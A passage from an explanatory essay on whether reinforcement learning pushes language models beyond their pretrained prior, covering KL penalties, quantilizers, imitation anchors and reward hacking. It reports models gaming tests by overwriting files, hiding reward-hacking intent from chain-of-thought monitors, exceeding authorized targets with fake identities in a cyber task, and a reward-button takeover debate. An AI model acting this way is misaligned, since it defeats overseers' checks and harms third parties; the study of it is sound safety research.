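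Even so, a model that never solves a problem in 8,192 attempts may still have some chance of solving it. If a model fails n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 8,192 failures is about 1 in 2,700. The true chance could also be practically zero. A training run that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, across many similar problems where the same method is useful, could easily find a method that didn't appear in 8,192 attempts.

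Programs that learned Go from random weights show that reinforcement learning can build abilities absent at the start. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because the space of possible answers is much larger. An answer that strays far from the prior is usually nonsense and earns a penalty, so training keeps steering the policy back toward the prior. They call the prior a "double-edged sword" because it constrains the policy in this way, but without it the policy would hardly ever earn any reward.

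Training can lead a policy to strategies that it had almost no chance of sampling at the start, even if each step relies only on samples that the current policy can realistically produce. Suppose a strategy has two parts, each with a probability of one in a million, and the second makes sense only after the first. The base model produces the whole strategy about once in 10¹² attempts, which is too rare to find in practice. But if the first part earns some reward by itself, a few million samples should be enough to find it, and training can then make it common. A few million more samples are then enough to find the second part.

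A model can get each step of a problem right fairly often and still almost never solve the whole problem. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to a half, it solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. Whether the solution counts as new depends partly on whether "new" refers to the individual steps or to their combination.

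A base model's pass@k can't establish how far training might go, because it measures what the model can reach from a fixed starting point, while on-policy training samples each round from the policy updated in the previous one. This gradual improvement requires something to reward along the way, either partial credit or easier problems that use the same skills. A curriculum is one way to provide such problems. If the tasks offer neither, progress again depends on sampling a correct solution by luck.

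### Twenty-nine solved problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues studied what training changes inside the network. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activity from all 13, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout training and they could track changes in its strength.

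Only about ten features, mostly in the late layers, changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas, and breaks between steps. The ones that weakened responded to units, to the people and objects in a problem, and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

This suggests that the model was learning how to format an answer, and the grading results support that. Du, Tang and colleagues graded each answer both strictly, requiring the correct result in the correct format, and leniently, ignoring the format. Short training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. They then boosted the strengthened features in the base model while it wrote, without changing its weights. Its strict score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%, and the lenient score again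 changed only modestly.

Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du, Tang and colleagues describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

In a separate test they used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and collected 29 grade-school problems that it got wrong when always choosing the likeliest token and got right after reinforcement learning. They sampled the base model 64 times on each:

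| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems by sampling before training, and its samples were correct almost a quarter of the time on average. The result shows that a model's single most likely answer is a poor guide to what it can do, and that training can solve such problems by making good answers more frequent. It provides little evidence about problems the base model solves once in a million attempts, because none of the 29 were that hard.

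Longer training raised the lenient score, which means that correct answers became more common. This could happen even if the base model could already produce them, so the gain doesn't show that training made new answers possible. Testing that would have required sampling the base model many times on the problems that only the longer run solved. The two results come from different models, so they can't be combined to settle the question.

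### Right answers and recognizable methods

Pass@k can also count a wrong solution that happens to end in the right answer, and this becomes more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, with one ambiguous case left out, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't account for the main result, although the AIME sample is very small.

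Checking solutions by reading them is also harder than it sounds. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME answers as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. A few lines later, it subtracts 805 instead of 905. It arrives at the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel. The method is sound, though, and a teacher might give it most of the marks.

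Automatic graders have a similar problem. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 56% chance of getting credit for it within 8,192 attempts. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern on them as in mathematics.

The sampling settings used in a test can also make a starting model's reach look smaller than it is. Yue and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, and at each step they kept only the most likely tokens that together covered 95% of the probability. With these settings, the agent at the locked door would only push or knock, and would never sing however many attempts it got. Their training runs sampled at a temperature of 1, so training may have explored options that the test made rarer or excluded.

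The starting model also matters if the aim is to learn about human text. Yue and colleagues began their mathematics comparisons with pretrained models, but ProRL began with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. When ProRL stays within its starting model's reach, that reach already includes what the model learned from DeepSeek-R1's discoveries. Several rounds of such training could move a model far from human writing even if each round appeared to add nothing compared with its starting model.

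But the biggest gap between these studies and the optimistic claim is that the studies count correct answers. A proof that any student would recognize and a proof that no mathematician can follow both score 1. The studies also treat a behavior as already present if the base model shows it once in 1,024 attempts, although a person who read a hundred of its answers would probably never see it. If training then makes that behavior the usual one, Wu and colleagues would correctly record no new solution, even though the people supervising the model had never seen it behave that way.

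## How closely training holds a model to its starting distribution

Training can make a rare behavior the usual one, so a designer who wants the trained model to stay human-plausible needs to limit how far training moves it. The best-known way is the KL penalty. It does hold the policy back, but the penalty for adopting a strategy that was once extremely rare can be surprisingly small.

### What the penalty does

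Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model writes a text x, and π(x) the probability that the policy in training does. The KL divergence is then:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the base model rarely would. If r(x) is the reward and β is the price of moving away, training tries to maximize:

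J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy would write only the text with the highest reward, over and over. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking.

With the penalty, one can work out the best policy exactly. Multiply the base model's probability for each text by e^(r(x)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

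π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log [π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, e^(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. "Evidence" here means only that a text earned reward, so a program that passes a speed test by printing stored answers counts as much as one that is really fast. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in real training runs, the average reward rose roughly in line with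 the square root of the KL divergence.

### A one-in-a-million behavior

Suppose some behavior has a probability of one in a million under the base model and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The formula multiplies the odds of the behavior by e^(1/β). (This is the factor B by which Wu and colleagues' ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer.) The result depends heavily on β:

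| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | About 1 million | About 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional odd behavior into almost the only thing the policy does. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect, because only the ratio of reward to β matters.

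Suppose the base model performs a behavior with probability 10⁻⁶. A policy that always performs it, and otherwise chooses as the base model would, has a KL divergence of log(1/10⁻⁶), or about 14 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Fourteen nats is about as surprising as 20 coin flips that all come up heads. If the behavior earns a reward of 1, it isn't worth the penalty of 1.4 at β = 0.1, but it is worth the penalty of 0.7 at β = 0.05. Over a 1,000-token answer, 14 nats averages 0.014 per token, which would be easy to overlook on a chart of per-token divergence.

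A designer can't simply make β large, because the penalty also slows the learning that the designer wants. Suppose an honest method starts at 1% and earns a reward of 1, and the designer chooses β so that the method's probability rises to 50%. This requires multiplying its odds by 99, which means a β of about 0.22. An exploit that starts at one in a million and also earns 1 would then rise only to about one in 20,000. But if the exploit earns 3, its multiplier is 99 cubed, or about 970,000, and the policy will use it about a third of the time. The penalty therefore protects well against rare behaviors only if they don't earn much more reward than common ones.

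In RLVR the reward usually can't exceed 1, so an exploit can't score higher than an honest solution that works. But on tasks where honest attempts nearly always fail, an exploit can easily score higher on average.

### Capping every action

The KL penalty limits an average, so a policy can move far on one behavior if it stays close on everything else. Quantilizers limit each action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

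The quantilizer keeps only the best fraction q of actions and scales up their probabilities to sum to 1, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q either. Choosing from the best 10% of actions multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the best 1% by at most 100. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

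A quantilizer limits rare behaviors much more tightly than a KL limit does. One that uses the best 1% of actions has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the quantilizer performs it at most once in 10,000 times. A policy limited only to the same KL divergence could perform it 38% of the time.

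But the limit is only a multiple of the harm the base distribution would do. If one in a million of its plans is disastrous, the best 1% contains at most one disaster in 10,000. If one in 100 is disastrous, the limit allows every plan in the best 1% to be a disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a base distribution with few disastrous plans to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, where a random choice is probably safe. It then asks how a designer could find such a distribution and estimate its expected harm, which the designer needs to know to choose q. A designer who keeps lowering q will see performance improve as the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

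A language model trained on a broad range of human writing is not obviously a trustworthy base. It assigns some probability to sabotage and fraud because people write about them, and its probabilities don't show whether a plan would be harmful in a situation that nobody has described.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One possible reason is that an agent picking from the best 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the starting distribution. A separate limit on each step therefore puts almost no limit on the whole plan. Sampling and ranking complete plans would avoid this, but the agent would have to predict how each plan would turn out.

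The agent might also build or become something less restrained. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely hand a decision to an all-out maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the agent has no particular reason to keep the restriction when it improves itself.

### Why imitation makes a weak anchor

The base model only predicts human behavior, and its predictions can differ from what humans would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this difference can remove the protection that a limit on KL divergence from the base model appears to give.

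Suppose a person would never perform some action, but an imitator that learned from the person gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is good by the usual measure, since KL(person‖imitator) is only about 0.001. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes performs the action the person never would. Safety depends on KL(policy‖person). Training the imitator keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, but that doesn't limit KL(policy‖person), even if the policy stays close to the imitator, because KL divergences don't satisfy the triangle inequality.

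One might expect more data to close the gap. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would close very slowly, even for an ideal learner. Their learner is a form of Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and any event that has never happened.
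2. Build a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event happens, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the greatest possible reward.
3. The program for the second hypothesis is longer by some number of bits, Δ. Its extra length covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number needed to set the target reward, and a small fixed amount of code.
4. The prior probability of the second hypothesis is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
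5. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change this ratio.
6. When the event does happen, the imitator must still give the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent can adopt that policy for a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits, however long it then keeps going.

If Δ were 20 bits, the divergence would be about 14 nats, as for the one-in-a-million behavior. The actual value would depend on the event and the reward. More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the events still unseen take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite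 enormous datasets.

In this argument, the imitator works correctly. A careful learner should be uncertain about what a person would do in an unprecedented situation, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behavior. An agent that optimizes hard can then pick whichever behavior earns the most reward among those the imitator couldn't rule out.

Another measure of distance would not necessarily work better. Cohen and colleagues proved that limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, fails even with a perfect imitator. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the reward. A finite KL limit at least rules out actions to which the imitator gives zero probability.

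### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art among pure text predictors. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

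The researchers first tried the usual penalty, which multiplies divergence by a fixed coefficient, but found no coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When the coefficient was large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. A sharp threshold like the one between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 would cause this problem. The researchers instead built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget, either 10 or 20 nats, over the whole episode.

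With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher's turn was blank, the student's usually was too, and the rating program gave a blank reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make the student reliably silent, but it still used nearly all of that budget on blank turns, with moderate success.

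Most of the divergence from the text predictor came in the first few turns. After several blank turns, the predictor assigns a high probability to more of them, so staying silent adds little further divergence. The average divergence per token is therefore misleading. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without raising the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but blank turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

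They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. A model of human text can therefore give a fair amount of probability to things that people would almost never do.

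The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't test the whole theory. Cohen and colleagues say that silence was simple for reasons particular to silence, so they haven't shown that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple. They did show that an agent can find a simple pattern that the predictor rarely produces unprompted and keep to it with little divergence from the predictor.

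### Asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the person that remain credible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three credible models of a driver put the chance of braking at 90%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of swerving at 10%, 20% and 5%. The imitator then brakes with probability 80% and swerves with probability 5%. In the remaining 15% of cases, a person decides what to do.

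If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues can raise the probability that the set contains the true description as high as they like by keeping more hypotheses, but the imitator then asks for help more often. An earlier theorem shows that the probability of asking goes to zero over time.

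"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes replacing the principle in its title with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows a practical way to build an imitator that follows the new principle, so the paper doesn't test one experimentally. It mentions training several models and comparing their predictions, but is reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all overlook the same thing. It also accepts that such a limit would somewhat reduce ability, and aims for decently superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best performance possible.

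### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to use a cautious prior, from robotics research. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a policy that is safe but not very good, such as one trained in a simulator. The agent also learns a model of how its environment responds to its actions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The designer defines a cost for harmful events, separate from the reward, and a budget d for the total cost of an episode.

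Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below d, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but not one with an estimated cost of 5. (The full rule discounts later costs.)

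The agent explores more boldly inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the safe policy when it can safely earn more without it.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent keeps within its budget in every episode, with a probability the designer can set in advance. The proof assumes that:

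- the safe policy really is safe under every environment the initial model considers possible
- the model's stated uncertainty always covers the truth
- the environment responds smoothly, with known limits on how abruptly outcomes can change, and with a simple kind of random noise

SOOPER's guarantee depends on predicted harm, not on resemblance to the starting policy. Its agent can end up behaving nothing like that policy, and in theory it approaches the best policy that stays within the harm budget. A KL penalty discourages harmless and harmful departures from the starting policy equally, and prevents neither entirely.

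The assumptions are demanding but reasonable for a robot with a few joints. They are much harder to meet for a language model that writes code and sends messages. Nobody has a model with reliable error bars for how people and computer networks respond to arbitrary text, and the smoothness assumption fails badly when a single character can break a program or delete a file. The designer would also need a cost function that covers the relevant harms, but unanticipated strategies are dangerous partly because they cause harms that nobody thought to include.

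### Staying close without a penalty

Published work differs on whether to keep the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with one. ProRL kept the penalty but changed the reference model during training, so the policy could move a little in every stage and end up far from the base model without ever incurring a large penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) left the penalty out. These research papers don't establish what the developers of the largest models do in 2026.

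Even without the penalty, there are limits on how far the policy moves from its starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers, across dozens of settings. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities.

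They traced this to KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The more a model had diverged, the more it had forgotten, regardless of the training method. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models, where both quantities are harder to measure.

An invented example shows why reinforcement learning moves a model less than training on a teacher's solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 8% of the time and with a diagram 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Discarding the failures leaves a policy that uses algebra 80% of the time and diagrams 20%. Its KL divergence from the original is log 10, or 2.3 nats, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that always succeeds is closer. If the model instead learns to copy a teacher whose method it originally used once in 10,000 attempts,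 it also always succeeds, but it moves 9.2 nats. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the first policy because it keeps reweighting what the model already does.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the advantage came from learning on the model's own samples or from penalizing wrong answers, since reinforcement learning usually does both. The source of the samples mattered most. A method that only rewarded the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that penalized wrong answers from another model behaved much like ordinary imitation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the low forgetting to on-policy data rather than to a KL penalty. It found that imitation worked nearly as well if the model generated fresh examples at every pass through the data, but not if all the examples came from the original model.

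These results partly support the claim that a language-model prior keeps behavior human-plausible. When many strategies earn full reward, on-policy training favors the ones that were already common, and those are likely to be human-plausible. But the theorem is about the closest policy among those that succeed, so a bias towards nearby solutions can't favor an honest solution that doesn't earn the reward. If the only successful strategy is an exploit that the starting model uses one time in a million, the closest successful policy uses it every time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 14 nats.

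The experiments also measured whether models kept their scores on tests of knowledge, coding and following instructions, but those scores are weak evidence of whether the models behave as people do. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines safety more directly, using the same formula for the best policy to study how much training on success changes the share of safe answers. If safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often, reweighting by success leaves that share unchanged. Otherwise, the paper derives an upper limit on the change, but the limit is too loose to help with rare exploits. When training raises a one-in-a-million behavior to 2.2%, the limit is 22, although a share can't change by more than 1.

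Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful requests, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger, to test models trained on mathematics or programming. The models complied no more often than before that training, and sometimes less often. This is reassuring about one kind of side effect, but it doesn't cover reward hacking. There, the unsafe way of completing a task succeeds because it is unsafe, so the assumption that safety and success are unrelated is false.

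### Strange words and strange plans

Drift is most visible in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Enough reinforcement learning can make this text harder to read, since the usual reward depends on the final answer, not the wording. A model might start switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence, or drop words it doesn't need.

A model's wording is a poor guide to whether its strategy is odd. A proof in a mixture of two languages may be the standard textbook one. A model can also describe an odd strategy in plain English. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which a reasoning model announced its reward hacks with remarks such as "Let's hack". In one case, to work around a missing software library, it wrote an empty imitation of the library and replaced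 19 files in the project with useless duplicates until the tests passed. When the researchers penalized such thoughts during training, the model stopped stating its intentions but kept cheating.

KL divergence doesn't separate the two either. Suppose a chain of thought switches language 50 times, and the base model would have given each switch a probability of 1%. The switches alone add 230 nats, while a one-in-a-million exploit written in ordinary English adds only 14. An alarm based on total divergence would flag the language switching and might miss the exploit.

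OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, concern a third property, how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in this property. According to the passage that *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces, OpenAI measured how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The decrease doesn't mean that the text became garbled, because even a fluent paragraph scores badly if it leaves out the misbehavior.

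OpenAI also tested how well Astra can control its own reasoning text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that it was being monitored. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only calls to software tools.

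This is more worrying if Astra hides things without being asked. OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, but was improving. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

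These figures don't measure distance from a base model or isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. An OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reported by Inc. Russia in November 2026, attributes the loss of transparency to growing ability, training methods, architecture and efforts to save computing power. A more capable model can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and shorter reasoning uses less computing power. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors, so control is only an indirect sign of risk.

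Architecture may matter more in future models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing anything down. The safety experts it interviewed did not necessarily blame this design for Astra's results, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend it until people could no longer see a model's reasoning steps at all. In that case, a model could move far from human ways of thinking while its remaining text stayed entirely human-plausible.

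A model can reason in readable language and still pursue an unacceptable strategy. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with a limited set of authorized targets. Financial Express reports that the model completed an attack on an outside party's software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects. The task's limits often appeared in its reasoning before it exceeded them. The behavior became much less common when the institute stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Human attackers also use false identities and malicious contributions, so neither the wording of the reasoning nor the plan would have seemed unusual to a security expert.

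## Harmful strategies that human text already contains

The NetHack agent that learned to hallucinate its oracle started from random weights and found the trick by playing. A language model's training text may already describe similar tricks. People have written a great deal about cheating, fraud, hacking, and AI systems that seize control of their own reward, so a policy pretrained on human text can try such things early in reinforcement learning.

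*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that a version of Haiku, a small Claude model, tried to tamper with a Python test in 0.02% of its answers. Nobody had trained it to cheat, but the prompt included the grading program, with comments that pointed out its flaw.

A cheat's starting probability also affects how quickly training makes it common. If a policy cheats with probability p and otherwise works honestly, and cheating earns Δ more reward on average, then each attempt under the plain REINFORCE rule with a small step size η raises p by about 2ηΔp²(1 − p)² on average. When p starts small, the number of attempts before cheating becomes common is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its starting value. A prior that raises the starting probability from one in a million to one in a thousand makes cheating common about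 a thousand times sooner.

### Pressing the reward button

People on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, argued about this in a thread called *Seriously, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile"?* The user TurnTrout described an agent with a pretrained network and a clever exploration method. A person watches the agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its activities make them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent, and TurnTrout asked what would happen next.

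Two standard predictions are that the agent kills the person and presses the button forever, or that it paralyzes the person's face into a smile. TurnTrout thought the first improbable and the second speculative, and expected the agent to learn a collection of habits tied to situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. TurnTrout also gave 80% odds that it is very hard to train an agent that, on reflection, cares only about commonly discussed quantities, such as reward or the number of happy people, and not about oddities such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

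A commenter objected that a pretrained model doesn't need exploration to learn that pressing the button earns more reward than doing what people want, since even GPT-3 would give that answer if asked. The commenter argued that the agent would only have to earn reward once after connecting its situation with the text about reinforcement learning and AI doom in its training data.

Another participant replied that this is a fact in the agent's model of the world, not a motive in its policy. People know they have reward centers in their brains, but most don't primarily care about stimulating them.

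The rejoinder explains how the knowledge could lead to the act without any prior motive:

1. The model has read about AI systems whose task is to make humans smile, and it gives some probability to being in that situation now.
2. It predicts the next action as it would predict the next line of a text, and the action it outputs is aimed at the button.
3. The action earns a lot of reward.
4. Training reinforces it, and the agent becomes one that presses the button.

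A supporter of this argument added that even after long training on human ratings, text prediction tends to dominate a model's behavior in some situations, so the actions that training reinforces are more likely to come from predicted text than from random moves. One participant called this a pretty good argument and became more convinced that developers should reward a model's reasoning and not its results.

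The reply explains the first press, but it explains less about what the agent learns from being rewarded for it. Reward strengthens whatever produced the press, which could be a habit limited to this button, an imitation of rogue AI in stories, or a general policy of doing whatever earns reward. These would lead to different behavior in a new situation.

Another comment in the thread suggests why it might matter when an agent first presses the button. Suppose an agent is reluctant to give up a strategy that has worked for a long time. A new strategy that earns ten times as much reward can still displace it, but one that earns 1.1 times as much may not. Such an agent may already have settled habits if it finds the button late, but if it knows about the button from text, it could try it before those habits form.

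OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and adjusting its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward. Knowledge of what earns reward therefore enters the reasoning that comes before an action, although this doesn't establish that reward is the model's ultimate goal.

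### Reading about cheating

Hu and colleagues tested whether text alone can change a model's tendency to cheat. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents. One set described a fictional world in which Claude is driven to maximize reward and often hacks it, and the other described a world in which Claude never hacks it. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. The researchers then trained pretrained models further on one set or the other.

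They tested the models on requests that slightly encouraged cheating. One request was for a persuasive technical review of a phone, and the model counted as cheating if it exaggerated the features or played down known problems. A second language model looked for cheating in the answers and for talk of maximizing reward in the reasoning. XL was the largest model in an internal series:

| Model and measure | Before the documents | After documents where Claude hacks | After documents where Claude never hacks |
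|---|---|---|---|
| XL, cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Training on documents about cheating roughly doubled how often these two models cheated, though one model in the series showed no increase. The documents about an honest Claude reduced cheating but increased the models' reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues suspect that this reasoning increased because some of those documents included the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

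In the Python test, which came after brief reinforcement learning on formatting alone, the documents about a cheating Claude raised attempts at tampering from 0.02% to 0.09%. Over the 460,800 answers of the mathematics run that Yue and colleagues describe, those rates would produce about 92 and 415 attempts, so a run of that size would include many attempts even without the extra documents. Only the model trained on the documents about a cheating Claude ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases, so the documents may have affected how often it succeeded more than how often it tried. The difference is uncertain because these events are so rare.

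More realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. Tampering fell to zero or nearly zero, but some milder effects, such as telling users what fits their politics, persisted in weaker form. Hu and colleagues then put models that showed very little reward-seeking after ordinary training into a toy environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, and those that had earlier been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often, so the effects of such text can stay hidden until a task rewards them.

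Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They trained the models on text far more concentrated on the subject than normal training data, and the extra training also made the models somewhat less capable.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

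The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options. The bad option was always tempting for an AI with almost any goal, because it offered something like more resources or protection from being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second:

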